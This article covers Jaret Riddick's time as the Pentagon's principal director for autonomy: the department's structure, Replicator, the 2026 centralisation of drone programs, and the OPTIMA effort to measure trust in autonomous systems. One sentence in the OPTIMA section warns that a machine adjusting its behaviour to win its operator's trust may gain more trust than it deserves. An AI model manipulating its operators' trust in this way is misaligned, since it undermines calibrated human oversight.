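# Jaret Riddick as the Pentagon's Principal Director for Autonomy

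## What was the Principal Director for Autonomy, and how did Riddick come to the post?

Jaret C. Riddick is an American engineer who was Principal Director for Autonomy at the US Department of Defense in the early 2020s. In that post, he was the Pentagon's senior official for research strategy on robots, drones, uncrewed boats and other machines that can carry out tasks without a person directing each step. He held it in the Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering, after nearly twenty years at an Army laboratory. As principal director, he led OPTIMA, an initiative to measure how far troops can trust such machines. The military services run most of their own autonomy programs, and he worked on strategy and coordination rather than running development.

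### The research and engineering office

The Pentagon created the office in 2018 by splitting an older office for acquisition and technology in two, as Congress had ordered. Michael Griffin was its first under secretary. Griffin (2020), in *Statement of Michael D Griffin*, told a House subcommittee that Congress had directed the office to advance technology across the department and, together with its counterpart for acquisition, to deliver advanced capabilities to the forces. He said the office had three parts. Research and Technology oversaw the laboratories and the department's ties with universities. Advanced Capabilities built prototypes and oversaw testing. Modernization, where Riddick would work, was to coordinate the department's investments in a short list of favored technologies.

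Griffin also oversaw several agencies, including DARPA, which funds high-risk research, and the Missile Defense Agency. For fiscal year 2021, the department requested $16.2 billion for all these organizations, including $12.8 billion for DARPA and the Missile Defense Agency. Its total request for research, development, testing and evaluation was $106.6 billion, so most of the research money was outside the office that was supposed to set its direction.

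A year later, Barbara McQuiston, then the office's acting head, explained its purpose to a Senate subcommittee in *Defense Innovation and Research* (McQuiston, 2021). She was concerned about the "valley of death", the gap between a working technology and a capability that troops can use, where many projects end. Modernization contributed the roadmap, a plan that sets out which research to fund, in what order, and for which military missions.

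Each modernization priority, a technology that the 2018 National Defense Strategy had chosen for focused investment, had a principal director. There were eleven priorities: 5G wireless networks, artificial intelligence, autonomous systems, biotechnology, cyber, directed energy (lasers and high-power microwaves), networked command and control, hypersonic flight, microelectronics, quantum science and space. Griffin asked for $3.2 billion for hypersonics, $597 million for microelectronics and $484 million for 5G, but gave no figure for autonomous systems or several of the others. For autonomy, that may be because the work was spread across programs for aircraft, ships and ground vehicles.

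*Autonomy and the National Defense Strategy* (Nickols, 2019) gives the clearest explanation of why autonomy made the list. Wayne Nickols presented these slides as Assistant Director for Autonomy, apparently an earlier title for the same job. An enemy can disable a remotely piloted aircraft by jamming its radio links, but an aircraft that can choose its own course can carry on despite jamming or the death or injury of its operators. Nickols also cited attacks too numerous or too fast for people to manage, and patrols too long to crew sensibly. Griffin gave more concrete examples: expendable uncrewed aircraft supporting crewed ones, vessels that stay out in severe seas, robotic ground vehicles that let a formation spread out, and eventually mixed swarms large enough to overwhelm an opponent. McQuiston also saw a way to get "cost-effective combat mass", meaning large numbers without the price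 of crewed platforms.

McQuiston told senators in April 2021 that the department had fielded intelligent autonomous systems only to a limited extent, mostly for intelligence and surveillance, and that their autonomy was largely limited to vehicles navigating on their own. Nickols had also listed obstacles, including the services' unwillingness to shrink their forces, doubts about how autonomous machines would behave, unsettled questions about who is liable for them, and the difficulty of testing them. When Riddick took the post, autonomy was a priority because of what officials expected of it, and these obstacles remained.

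### What the Pentagon meant by autonomy

Nickols defined autonomy as "the freedom to select a course of action" in pursuit of objectives that a higher authority has set. An autonomous system can choose and carry out actions within set limits without step-by-step human direction. For example, a commander decides that a convoy needs supplies at a certain place, and an autonomous truck works out how to get there.

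Remote control is different from autonomy, although it often involves the same hardware. A photograph in *Army's Project Convergence emphasizes importance of synced technologies* (Thompson, 2022) shows Private Daniel Candales, a soldier of the 82nd Airborne Division, operating a robotic vehicle with a controller at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona in October 2021. Nobody rides in the vehicle, but Candales makes the choices while he steers it. During the exercise that followed, soldiers also tried the vehicle for "semi-autonomous" reconnaissance and resupply. Whether a machine counts as autonomous can therefore depend on how its operators are using it.

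Artificial intelligence is the other related field. The research and engineering office defined it in 2022 as the software engineering discipline of getting programs to do tasks "that currently require human intelligence". One of McQuiston's examples was predictive maintenance software, which estimates when a part will need attention. This is AI without autonomy, because a mechanic still decides what to do. An uncrewed surveillance craft that plots and follows its own route is an example of autonomy, and it may well use AI. McQuiston expected AI to make longer-term autonomy possible, but a robot that avoids obstacles using hand-written rules can have some autonomy without machine learning.

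The office's 2022 definition of autonomy was looser than the one Nickols had used. It described a branch of engineering that lets robots do more "while limiting the need for human interaction". A better autopilot meets that definition because it saves the operator some work. Nickols required the machine to have a choice to make, and his definition also included the higher authority. His version is more useful for thinking about trust, because a commander who relies on an autonomous system is relying on its choices.

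### The duties of the post

The Pentagon first called these officials assistant directors. When it was filling the jobs, a spokeswoman told the trade publication Inside Defense that they would lead the development and execution of the modernization roadmaps, in coordination with the rest of the department (*Pentagon hires directors to oversee key research and engineering portfolios*).

The fullest account of Riddick's duties is an official biography hosted by the University of Colorado, with a file name dated 22 October 2021. It describes him as the senior defense official responsible for "unifying and advancing" the department's strategy for robotic and autonomous systems. He was to establish a department-wide roadmap built around missions; assess work on autonomy in the department, other government agencies, industry, universities and abroad; and conduct outreach across the defense community.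 He was also to lead independent technical work of some kind, but the biography's sentence is missing the noun, which is probably "analysis" or "assessment".

The biography does not give him a budget or the authority to start, stop or redirect the military services' programs. A later biography, DefenseScoop's *Jaret Riddick*, similarly emphasizes coordination, strategy and moving research into use. His superior, Holliday (2022), gave the most ambitious description in *DDRE (Modernization) 101*, telling an industry audience that principal directors were meant to work quickly, "set the technical direction for the Department" in their fields and ensure that technologies reached operational use. That last task is difficult for an official who depends on the services to buy the technology. A principal director could write the plan and argue for it, with the under secretary's backing if he could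 get it, but the services would have to carry out most of it.

Riddick reported directly to the Director of Defense Research and Engineering for Modernization, who in March 2022 was Maynard Holliday. Holliday's organization chart from that month lists eleven principal directors under him, including Riddick for autonomy and a Dr. Crisman for AI and machine learning. According to *Maynard Holliday*, a National Defense Industrial Association speaker biography from the same period, he oversaw all eleven and their roadmaps, described there as comprehensive strategies to guide choices in each area. Holliday had been a robotics professional at two national laboratories and had worked on safety metrics for autonomous vehicles at the RAND Corporation, according to the Department of War's *Maynard Holliday*.

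He may not have been Riddick's first superior. In August 2021, Leishman (2021) reported in *Two Six Names Defense Cyber Official Daniel Ragsdale as New Vice President* that Daniel Ragsdale, a former principal director for cyber, had briefly been acting head of Modernization before leaving for industry. Whether Riddick worked for Ragsdale depends on when Riddick arrived.

### From the Army Research Laboratory to the Pentagon

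Riddick trained as a mechanical engineer, earned a doctorate in engineering mechanics from Virginia Tech, and came to autonomy through work on vehicles. According to Defense News' *Dr. Jaret C. Riddick*, a speaker biography written before his Pentagon appointment, he joined the Army Research Laboratory, which does the Army's longer-range science, in 2002 and became a team leader there in 2012. He stayed at the laboratory for nearly twenty years, with temporary assignments to headquarters offices in Washington.

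During one of those loans, he worked in the Pentagon's old acquisition office as the main coordinator of oversight for the tactical wheeled vehicle programs, including the multi-billion-dollar Joint Light Tactical Vehicle, according to Military Trader's *Army Research Laboratory names new vehicle technology director*. This gave him early experience of the relationship he would later have to manage in the autonomy post, between a central official and programs that others ran.

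In February 2018 the laboratory made him head of its Vehicle Technology Directorate (U.S. Army, *Laboratory names vehicle technology director*, 2018). The directorate had about 120 people and, according to Defense News, annual revenue of $40 million. It worked on engines, vehicle structures, logistics and what the Army called platform intelligence, and a main aim was to have soldiers team with ground robots and uncrewed aircraft. Under Riddick it set up a robotics research campus at Graces Quarters, the laboratory's 200-acre proving ground for robots. This part of his career was the closest to the questions he later took up, because engineers use a proving ground to test whether robots that work well indoors also work well in mud and woods.

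Riddick's last leadership job at the laboratory was Director of Strategic Initiatives, where he coordinated its part in Project Convergence. Olderog (2021), in *AFC highlights Project Convergence, latest initiatives*, described the project as a "campaign of learning" toward a system for managing battle with AI and machine learning. It included field exercises like the one at Yuma, and after the 2021 round, commanders stressed that the services needed common data standards to work together. Riddick had to get a large laboratory to support a project bigger than any of its directorates. The autonomy post required the same kind of work across a whole department, where he would have less formal authority.

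These biographies don't include Riddick's start date or an account of how the Pentagon chose him. He held the post by late October 2021, according to his official biography. Before leaving the laboratory, he worked on Project Convergence, which the Army was publicizing by September 2020, so a rough earliest date for his start is 2020. A start between 2020 and October 2021 is also consistent with a career of nearly twenty years that began in 2002, but the exact month and year remain uncertain.

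Riddick appears on Holliday's chart in March 2022. The National Security Innovation Network (2022), a Pentagon program office that works with universities and start-ups, reported remarks he made as principal director that summer at the Purdue University summit that launched OPTIMA. He still held the title when he spoke at a conference on uncrewed systems on 22 September 2022, as DefenseScoop's *Pentagon may take a page out of Tesla’s playbook* reported.

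By spring 2023 he was publishing from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Its staff page dates his first listed article, on lessons from the war in Ukraine, to March 2023, while the CSET annual report for that year appears to put it in April. He therefore left the Pentagon between late September 2022 and early spring 2023. If he started close to the date of the biography, he may have held the post for little more than a year. He has since left Georgetown.

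### "Trusted AI and Autonomy"

Riddick's portfolio came from a list of eleven modernization priorities. On 1 February 2022, while he was in the post, Under Secretary Heidi Shyu replaced that list with fourteen "critical technology areas", set out in the Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering's *USD(R&E) Technology Vision for an Era of Competition* (2022). Autonomy no longer had its own entry but shared one with artificial intelligence, called "Trusted AI and Autonomy".

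Shyu sorted the fourteen areas into three groups. She put this one among the "effective adoption areas", where a lively commercial sector already existed, rather than with emerging sciences such as quantum or defense-specific fields such as hypersonics. Her stated policy for these areas was to adopt the best commercial technology quickly and save the department's own development money for what only the military needs. For autonomy, that shifted some of the work from inventing technology to judging what others had invented. The word "trusted" also suggests this emphasis on evaluation. Shyu promised a focus on "evidence-based AI-assurance", which means gathering evidence that a system does what its makers claim.

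She still defined AI and autonomy separately within the shared entry, and the staff did not merge at once. Holliday's March 2022 slides show the new fourteen areas, but also the old arrangement of eleven directors, with autonomy and AI under different people. Riddick was still principal director for autonomy alone that September. The joint title was in use by August 2024, when Kimberly Sablon spoke at an industry conference as principal director for Trusted Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, according to the Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering's *The Importance of AI* (2024).

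The list changed again in November 2025, when the renamed Office of the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering (2025) cut it to six areas, with "Applied Artificial Intelligence" listed first.

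## How did he try to coordinate autonomy across the services, and what came of it?

Riddick had no stated authority over the services' programs, so he had to coordinate them by persuasion. He could bring researchers together, as he did at the Purdue summit, and advise his superiors on which work deserved money. If the Navy preferred its own plans for uncrewed boats, he had to persuade it otherwise.

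### Why the services had the upper hand

Officials far senior to Riddick had struggled with the same arrangement. Kathleen Hicks, deputy secretary of defense from 2021 to 2025, and Aaron Sherman, her former speechwriter, give two examples in *Move Fast and Scale* (2026). Robert Gates, as defense secretary, had great difficulty persuading Air Force leaders that Predator and Reaper drones should be a lasting part of their force. Some years later, the Navy scaled back its plans for UCLASS, a surveillance and strike drone that would fly from aircraft carriers, and the project became the MQ-25, which mainly refuels other aircraft. Hicks and Sherman allow that this may have been the wisest course, but they say it was generally accepted that UCLASS had met cultural resistance.

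Congress had also strengthened the services' position. In January 2021, the department was still absorbing reforms that moved oversight of procurement from the Pentagon's central staff to the services. In July 2023, Senate appropriators wrote that delegating these decisions had generally made them faster and sounder. According to Hicks and Sherman, the appropriators also tended to resist centrally managed funds. A principal director who wanted to run his own joint autonomy program would have needed them to fund it.

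The central staff could still get projects started. Through the Rapid Defense Experimentation Reserve, the department chose promising technologies for joint field experiments. Of the first 23 projects, nine proved mature enough to pass to the services for further development and production. Hicks and Sherman present this as a good result, and it may be, but even those nine needed a service to take them on. It is unclear whether Riddick had any part in the program.

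### The roadmap and two claimed achievements

Little is public about the autonomy roadmap beyond the instruction to write one. The documents describing Riddick's job don't include the roadmap, and his later biographies don't mention it. It is unclear whether he finished it, which research it favored, or whether the department published any of it.

According to the later DefenseScoop biography, he also "led efforts to advance autonomy for undersea warfare with allied partners", but it doesn't name the allies, the vehicles or the program. The work could plausibly have been part of AUKUS, the security pact between Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States, but neither this biography nor the longer version from the Potomac Officers Club, which runs events for government contractors, mentions the pact. These biographies are also the only sources for the claim that he led the effort.

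The other claim is that he provided strategic analysis to support the newest "university-affiliated research center", a university laboratory that does long-term research for the Pentagon. This may be Howard University's Research Institute for Tactical Autonomy (RITA), whose subject and emphasis on trustworthy autonomy fit his work. Shannon Arnold, a senior research scientist there, argues that military leaders won't deploy technology they find harmful or threatening, so investment in it is wasted. Riddick also has a bachelor's degree from Howard. But his biographies don't name the center, and RITA's interview with Arnold doesn't mention him, so the match is only a reasonable guess. Even if it is right, his analysis could have been anything from a short memo to the case that won the funding.

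### The 2023 case for shared tools

In September 2023, after Riddick had left the Pentagon, CSET published an article on how the department should organize its autonomy work. The article, apparently by Riddick and perhaps colleagues, is the clearest statement of how he thought coordination should work. Two members of Congress, Rob Wittman and Dutch Ruppersberger, had proposed a Joint Autonomy Office inside the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), the Pentagon's central office for data and AI. Senate appropriators had not gone that far, but had recommended an extra $50 million for the CDAO to build an "autonomy enterprise platform".

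The article begins by observing that responsibility for autonomy was spread across many laboratories, innovation hubs and other centers. That arrangement had produced decades of useful research and prototypes but was poorly suited to delivering systems in large numbers. Commanders who would use the machines had only ad hoc ways to say what they needed. A central office might help, but the services worried about how much control it would take, and they feared rigid rules and long waits for decisions.

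The proposed way around this was to give the services the software infrastructure they lacked for collecting data, labeling it, and building and updating the software. Past programs had shown, according to the article, that this infrastructure is the most critical part of an autonomy program. Suppose an Army team is teaching a truck to recognize ditches and a Marine Corps team is doing the same for a smaller vehicle. If each has to collect and label its own images while rushing to deliver a vehicle, they will duplicate work or skip it. The article also warned that government teams would write tools too weak for production use.

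The CDAO would therefore supply cloud computing, stores of sensor data, labeling, commercial testing tools and advice on evaluation. It would not write new standards or policies, or develop autonomy software itself. This was politically shrewd, because the Senate report that recommended the $50 million also defended the services' control over acquisition. Appropriators were evidently more willing to pay for shared infrastructure than for central control of programs.

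The argument has two weak points. First, a shared data library works only if its contributors record data in compatible ways, so someone must set at least a few standards. Army commanders had drawn a similar lesson from Project Convergence in 2021. Second, the article says the department clearly needs "a focused entity empowered to oversee and drive" the delivery of autonomous systems. An office with that power could supply useful tools, but it would also be the kind of overseer the services feared. The article suggests the CDAO for both jobs without explaining what would happen if a service refused its advice.

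### What happened with Replicator

Hicks had announced Replicator, the first big test of these ideas, on 28 August 2023. The department would field thousands of "attritable" autonomous systems, meaning ones cheap enough to risk losing, within 18 to 24 months. It aimed to counter China's advantage in numbers of ships, missiles and people.

The services nominated systems and ran the programs, while the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's link to commercial technology firms, coordinated them. Hicks and Admiral Christopher Grady, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, chaired quarterly meetings to settle disputes and clear obstacles. Officials could agree on a secure call that a system met a military need, instead of passing a memo between offices for weeks. Hicks didn't create a central drone agency. According to her and Sherman, they avoided full centralization partly because earlier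 centralized efforts had left little lasting change in the services.

Riddick's post was meant to provide this kind of coordination, but the department's second-ranking official was doing it. Her office could also find money, although not easily. Replicator's first phase cost about $1 billion over two years, and Congress passed the 2024 defense budget six months late, so the department had to redirect funds from other accounts.

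The results seem to have fallen short, at least by the deadline. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026) cites a former defense official who said the department had fielded only hundreds of systems by summer 2025. Hicks and Sherman quote what are probably the same remarks more fully, with hundreds delivered by June and thousands more under contract. They say they don't know whether enough arrived by the end of August. The true count is uncertain because the department kept most of the details secret, and some members of Congress complained that they couldn't get information either. Replicator outlasted the administration that started it, and in December 2025 the commander of US forces in the Indo-Pacific said it was "very much alive".

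Responsible Statecraft's *DoD promised a 'swarm' of attack drones. We're still waiting* summarizes Wall Street Journal reporting that some systems were unreliable and others were too expensive or too slow to make in the necessary quantities. Some were unfinished or existed only as concepts when officials picked them. The Pentagon also struggled to buy software that could command large numbers of different drones.

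The software trouble gives the CSET article some support, since a team responsible for one drone will tend to neglect software that connects many makers' drones. But the department had chosen seven companies to work on autonomy and command software for Replicator, so it hadn't overlooked the problem. And better data libraries and testing tools wouldn't have made an expensive drone cheap or turned a concept into a product.

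The article had suggested that the CDAO take over long-term coordination after two successful years. Instead, Replicator went to a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group under Special Operations Command.

### The drone office of 2026

In 2026 the Pentagon tried to centralize control of its uncrewed systems. On 29 June, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo, *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems*, that created a single manager for most of the department's drones, uncrewed boats and ground robots, the software that guides them, and defenses against enemy drones.

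The manager has powers that Riddick's biographies do not list among his. The manager decides whether a program advances through development and can order changes to the budgets the services submit, with the deputy secretary settling disputes. The manager also sets joint technical standards and can stop a system from reaching the field. The research and engineering office, where Riddick had worked, provides administrative support, and its under secretary sits on the manager's executive board.

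But the services kept some of the largest programs. *Hegseth creates powerful new drone office, pulling authority from the military services* (Scanlon, 2026) lists the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft and the MQ-25, the tanker that came out of UCLASS, among the exceptions. It also reports that the department's latest budget request included $53.6 billion for autonomous drone platforms. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, now under the manager, started in late 2025 with $225 million, according to The Cipher Brief's *The Pentagon’s $54 Billion Bet on Autonomous Warfare*.

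Hegseth's solution is nearly the reverse of the one in the 2023 article. The manager is supposed to enforce standards and direct spending, while shared tools get much less attention. But the diagnosis is similar. When the Navy set up its own manager for robotic systems in August, *Department of the Navy Establishes Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager* (2026) blamed years of fragmented practices that had "dispersed accountability".

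That resemblance is weak evidence of influence. Complaints about fragmentation were common in the Pentagon, and neither the June memo nor the Navy's announcement mentions Riddick. Hicks and Sherman name several officials whose advice on autonomy shaped Replicator, including Michael Horowitz from the Pentagon's policy office, but not Riddick, who had left the department months earlier.

### The Autonomous Warfare Command

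Hegseth went further on 30 September 2026, announcing a new four-star command for autonomous warfare (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). In June, a Senate committee had already put a similar command in its version of the annual defense bill (Novelly, 2026, *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command*).

A combatant command normally directs forces that the services have trained and equipped. Hegseth wants this one to have "service-like authorities", including its own budget, personnel and power to buy equipment. He argued that Ukraine's experience showed the need for an adaptable system in which the people fighting with drones work directly with the people designing and buying them. That would address the complaint in the 2023 article that commanders had only ad hoc influence over new technology. It would do so by giving a military command buying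 power instead of asking the CDAO to act as go-between.

The command doesn't fully exist yet. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported a plan to consult Congress on the command's powers by 31 December, nominate a commander by 7 January 2027 and begin initial operations by 1 October. If Congress doesn't pass the necessary legislation, the planners say Hegseth can delegate powers he already has. It's unclear how much those powers would cover.

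Money is another problem, because the start-up funds are supposed to come from a reconciliation bill, a budget measure that can pass the Senate with a simple majority. *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command* (Myers, 2026) reported in October that the bill's passage was in doubt. Each service will also set up its own component of the command, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026), so the new commander may still have to bargain with the services.

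Critics object to the cost and the loss of oversight. In *Pete Hegseth's Military of the Future*, Turse (2026) quotes a former Pentagon official who said to "expect a fiasco financially". Another predicted that institutional inertia would get in the way. Gabe Murphy of Taxpayers for Common Sense, a group that monitors government spending, said the command's purpose was to "cut out the oversight that autonomous systems so desperately need". Hegseth had suggested testing weapons on battlefields where feasible.

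Murphy describes the motive more harshly than Hegseth, who cited speed of adaptation. The warnings about cost are predictions about a command with few published details. The worry about testing is better supported. Scanlon reports that Hegseth cut the Pentagon's independent testing office from 126 civilian jobs to 30 in 2025. Government auditors found that the office now monitors only 15 of about 110 active programs on one fast-track buying route. Under the June memo, the manager responsible for fielding drones quickly also oversees their operational testing and decides when they are ready for mass production.

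## What was OPTIMA, and how was trust to be measured?

OPTIMA, short for Operational Trust in Mission Autonomy, was Riddick's attempt to use numbers in deciding whether troops could depend on an autonomous vehicle or weapon before the Pentagon sent it into the field.

Riddick wanted to engineer trust, while other defense officials often talked about it as a level of comfort that commanders and troops would reach with their machines. According to DefenseScoop, he told the uncrewed systems conference in September 2022 that trust was a product and a "quantifiable asset on the battlefield", not an emotion or "something that will just happen over time".

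The official description, in Purdue University's *Summit on Trusted Autonomy Research & Technology* (2022), differs slightly. It describes the product as "trusted autonomy", for use in complex, contested missions and in human-machine teams, where people and autonomous systems share a task and adjust to each other. A contractor can deliver a machine and evidence of how it behaves, but not a soldier's confidence in it, which also depends on training and experience. Riddick's remarks sometimes treat the product as the machine and its evidence, and sometimes as the soldier's confidence. OPTIMA looks more practical under the first meaning.

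### Trust, trustworthiness and calibration

Trust is a person's willingness to rely on a machine, and trustworthiness is how far the machine's behavior justifies that reliance. A soldier may rely on a bad machine because it has happened to work so far, or ignore a good one because it failed once early on. Trust is calibrated when it matches the machine's trustworthiness in the situation at hand. Taylor (2022), in *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy*, names the two kinds of mismatch: "misuse" is deferring to the machine when one shouldn't, and "disuse" is failing to use it when one should.

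An operator's behavior is a poor measure of trust or teamwork, as an invented example shows. Suppose a machine examines 100 images of vehicles, proposes whether each is friendly or hostile, and is right 80 times. Its operator accepts 95 of the proposals and rejects five. The operator must have accepted between 15 and 20 wrong proposals, depending on which five were rejected, even though a 95% acceptance rate looks like strong trust and perhaps good teamwork.

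| Proposals rejected | Wrong proposals accepted | Right proposals rejected | Correct decisions out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five wrong | 15 | 0 | 85 |
| One wrong, four right | 19 | 4 | 77 |
| Five right | 20 | 5 | 75 |

The acceptance rate is 95% in every case. An operator who catches five mistakes improves on the 80 correct decisions the machine would have made alone, but one who rejects proposals at random will end up near the middle row, and the team will do worse than the machine.

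Lowering it to 80% to match the machine's accuracy wouldn't solve the problem. An operator who accepts exactly the 80 right proposals makes no mistakes, while one who rejects 20 right proposals and accepts everything else makes only 60 correct decisions.

The operator also can't tell from the machine's overall accuracy when to be careful. Say it was right on 49 of 50 images taken in daylight and 31 of 50 taken in fog. Calibrated trust would then mean accepting most of the daylight proposals and checking the fog ones. Safety also depends on which mistakes the machine makes, because mistaking a friendly truck for a hostile one can kill the people in it. And an operator may accept 95 proposals only because there is no time to check them.

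The Pentagon's autonomy office already had a definition of trustworthiness that took the operator into account. It came from a study the office had sponsored by David Tate of the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that does research for the government. *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy* (Tate, 2021) defines a system as trustworthy to the extent that it dependably does its job well and avoids doing undesirable things, and that the people meant to work with it will dependably use it correctly.

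The last condition is the unusual one. Tate's example is a self-driving car whose driver must act suddenly and decisively after hours of boredom. People do this very badly, so the car can't be trustworthy even if its software works as designed. He also cites AI systems for reading medical images that helped doctors find cancers in controlled experiments, but raised costs without improving detection in ordinary clinical use. A trust metric that worked on a test range could fail among soldiers for similar reasons.

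### The summit at Purdue

The Summit on Trusted Autonomy Research and Technology (START), held at Purdue on 28 and 29 June 2022, launched OPTIMA. The organizers wanted the summit to produce a multi-year plan for research and investment in trusted autonomy. Shreyas Sundaram, one of the Purdue hosts, said it wasn't enough for people to declare that they trusted a machine. "We need to have numbers associated with it", he said in Purdue University's *Purdue ICON hosts Summit on Trusted Autonomy with DoD*.

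The organizers split the work into three problems. The National Security Innovation Network (NSIN), which supported the event, gives their wording in its advance agenda, *Summit on Trusted Autonomy Research & Technology*.

One problem was how people perceive and trust autonomous systems. Participants were to propose metrics for this, propose methods to "measure and modify human trust", and identify the features of human decision-making that designers should consider. Modifying trust can mean lowering it, since the operator in the invented example should trust the system less when fog comes in.

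Another was the trustworthiness of the machine: how to measure it, and how a system might improve it "dynamically", meaning while in use. For instance, a ground robot might slow down when mud covers one of its cameras. This is the most familiar engineering problem of the three, since testers can observe what a machine does without having to find out what people think of it.

The remaining problem on the agenda was how to judge a human-machine team's effectiveness, measure "bidirectional trust", and adjust that trust through a closed loop, in which the system measures something, responds, and measures again. A robot's trust in its operator could be an estimate of how far to rely on the operator's input. For example, if an operator began approving every alert within half a second, the software might prompt the operator to look again before it acted.

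Such a loop could also do harm, because a machine that adjusts its behavior to gain its operator's trust may gain more trust than it deserves. The agenda's stated aim for the loop was "improving mission effectiveness", which is a better target than trust itself if someone can measure it.

Purdue ICON's *Summit on Trusted Autonomy Research and Technology (START)*, a page written after the event, lists the participants. Robert Walker, from a Navy warfare center at Crane, Indiana, introduced the human problem. Paul Decker of the Army's Ground Vehicle Systems Center introduced the machine problem. Laura Steckman of the Air Force Office of Scientific Research introduced the team problem. A panel of defense researchers, academics, and people from investment or business followed each talk.

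The page lists 68 academics, 23 people from the Defense Department, 12 from venture capital and 15 others, including staff from small companies, Boeing and NASA. That totals 118, although Purdue's news article put attendance at over 120. The meeting was about what makes troops rely on a robot, but many of those attending studied or built robots. The Defense Department attendees came largely from laboratories, research agencies and headquarters offices. No combat unit appears on the list, though the Air Force and Navy entries could include people who operate such machines.

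The main activity was brainstorming. After each panel, participants broke into teams that deliberately mixed people from different sectors, and they covered boards with sticky notes. The agenda gave each session an hour, plus half an hour for the teams to report back. The organizers collected more than 2,000 "thoughts and ideas", or about 17 for every person on the attendance list.

These ideas were a starting point for metrics. To turn one into a validated metric, researchers would have to define it precisely enough for two teams to get the same number from the same exercise, then show that the number predicts how well a machine and its operators perform. The organizers did not describe any such tests in their accounts or say which ideas were kept. NSIN said the research and engineering office would next brief others in the department on the findings.

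Riddick told a local newspaper that the summit's name "doesn't imply that we're starting in an area where there's nothing". Researchers had already tried out team trust metrics in 2020 on crews at Fort Carson in Colorado, who were using crewed vehicles alongside armed robotic ones in live-fire gunnery. *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles*, by Brewer, Baker and colleagues, describes that work. One of the paper's authors, Kristin Schaefer, appears to be the Army researcher Kristin Schaefer-Lay who sat on START's panel about machines.

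### From a metric to a purchase

At the September conference, Riddick said that with good metrics, "an engineering state of trust" could be characterized and parameterized. He seems to have meant that a few measured quantities could describe that state, much as temperature and pressure describe the condition of an engine.

The metrics would depend on the system and the mission. For a driverless supply truck working at night, to take another invented example, one metric might be how much warning the truck gives before a person needs to take over. Researchers would then have to connect the metric to operational effectiveness. The warning time would be worth paying for, and the metric useful to a commander, only if field trials showed that trucks giving enough warning, say at least 20 seconds, crashed less and delivered more.

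Once it had that connection, the department could write guidance for program managers, the officials who run the purchase of particular systems. A manager could make the 20 seconds a contract requirement and reject trucks that did not meet it. In Riddick's account, this is how the Pentagon would know it was "buying trusted autonomy".

He also saw a market in measuring trust. Small companies could offer a program metrics suited to its system, and researchers would have a reason to keep looking for better ones. START had been planned with this in mind and closed with a showcase of three young companies, Ubicept, MVision and Pierce Aerospace. David Honey, the deputy under secretary, told the summit that industry had put more than $97 billion into mobility and autonomy start-ups in 2021. Private investors were clearly interested in autonomy, but they would not necessarily pay for ways to measure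 trust.

Standards would come last, after what Riddick called the "exploration" phase, in which the department searched for useful metrics. Once it had found places in the buying process where it could offer "some real guidance", it would move into "exploitation", and standards would let many programs use what it had learned. The department was still in the exploration phase in September 2022, and Riddick left the Pentagon within about six months.

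The weakest link in the chain is between a metric and operational effectiveness. Every later step depends on trials that compare real missions, and those trials are expensive even for one vehicle. The chain also starts with metrics for a particular system and mission but ends with standards that are supposed to apply widely. A threshold of twenty seconds might suit a truck but not a drone that intercepts missiles. A common standard would probably have to cover how programs choose and test their metrics, and let each program set its own thresholds.

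It is also unclear whose trust the metrics would measure. Tate argues that a commander or a buying official needs assurance, meaning enough justified confidence in a system's trustworthiness to authorize its use in specified conditions. An operator needs to rely on the machine appropriately, which also takes training, familiarity and a good interface. So a manager could buy a truck with an excellent warning system, and its crew might still switch the autonomy off. Partly for this reason, Tate called it "simply wrong" to believe that design and testing can build trust into a system. Riddick's chain is a sensible way to buy trustworthy machines, but it would need another step after delivery to produce calibrated trust.

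The services would also have to want OPTIMA. At an event on 13 September 2022, Riddick said he hoped it would be "not another mandate, but a value proposition", as NSIN (2022) reported. He had to work by persuasion, and a program manager with a deadline would adopt OPTIMA's standards only if they made the job easier, for example by settling arguments about whether a system was ready. However, standards written into a contract still feel much like a mandate to the company that has to meet them.

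### How far the follow-on work got

A team connected with the Johns Hopkins Institute for Assured Autonomy, one of START's partners, searched for metrics. *Designing for Trust*, published in July 2023 in the proceedings of a symposium on trustworthy autonomous systems, describes a "human-centered" method, which starts from the people who live and work around the machines. Its stated purpose was to "begin to identify and develop" metrics of operational trust, so a year after the summit this work was still at an early stage.

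Its references, which give some idea of the method, include studies of why groups often brainstorm badly and of "brainwriting", in which people write ideas down instead of calling them out. Brainwriting may explain the sticky notes at Purdue. The team also cites work on "wicked problems", a planners' term for problems that people can't define cleanly or finish solving. Several cited web pages, including Purdue's and NSIN's, have access dates in February 2022, which suggests that the partners were preparing at least four months before START.

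The Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit that advises the government on space systems, went as far as building a software prototype. *Using Human-Machine Teaming to Accelerate Operational Trust in Mission Autonomy* (Tschan, O'Brien and Langford, 2021) presents it in slides that the research and engineering office paid for. The slides have a 2021 copyright notice but quote an article about START, so the team must have finished this version after the summit.

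OPTIMA was supposed to improve human-machine teaming, which the Aerospace team also proposed to use to improve OPTIMA itself. Its software would learn a job by watching a person do it, and people would come to trust it because they had trained it. The plan had six levels, from 0, where the person does everything and the software records and offers comparisons with past cases, to 5, where the machine decides and acts independently.

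The demonstration used the story of Little Red Riding Hood. A person sees big ears, big eyes and big teeth, identifies a wolf, and chooses to run away, scream or look for a woodcutter. A neural network receives the same features and outputs a probability for each action, along with data about which features influenced its output. A third participant, the "teaming coordinator", compares the two answers and the reasons for them, and can require more training for the network.

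The team then tried the same arrangement on photographs. In one case the person answered "collie" and the machine's output was "Shetland sheepdog, maybe collie", so the coordinator checked which parts of the picture the machine was using. In another, the machine misidentified a drone that the person had identified correctly.

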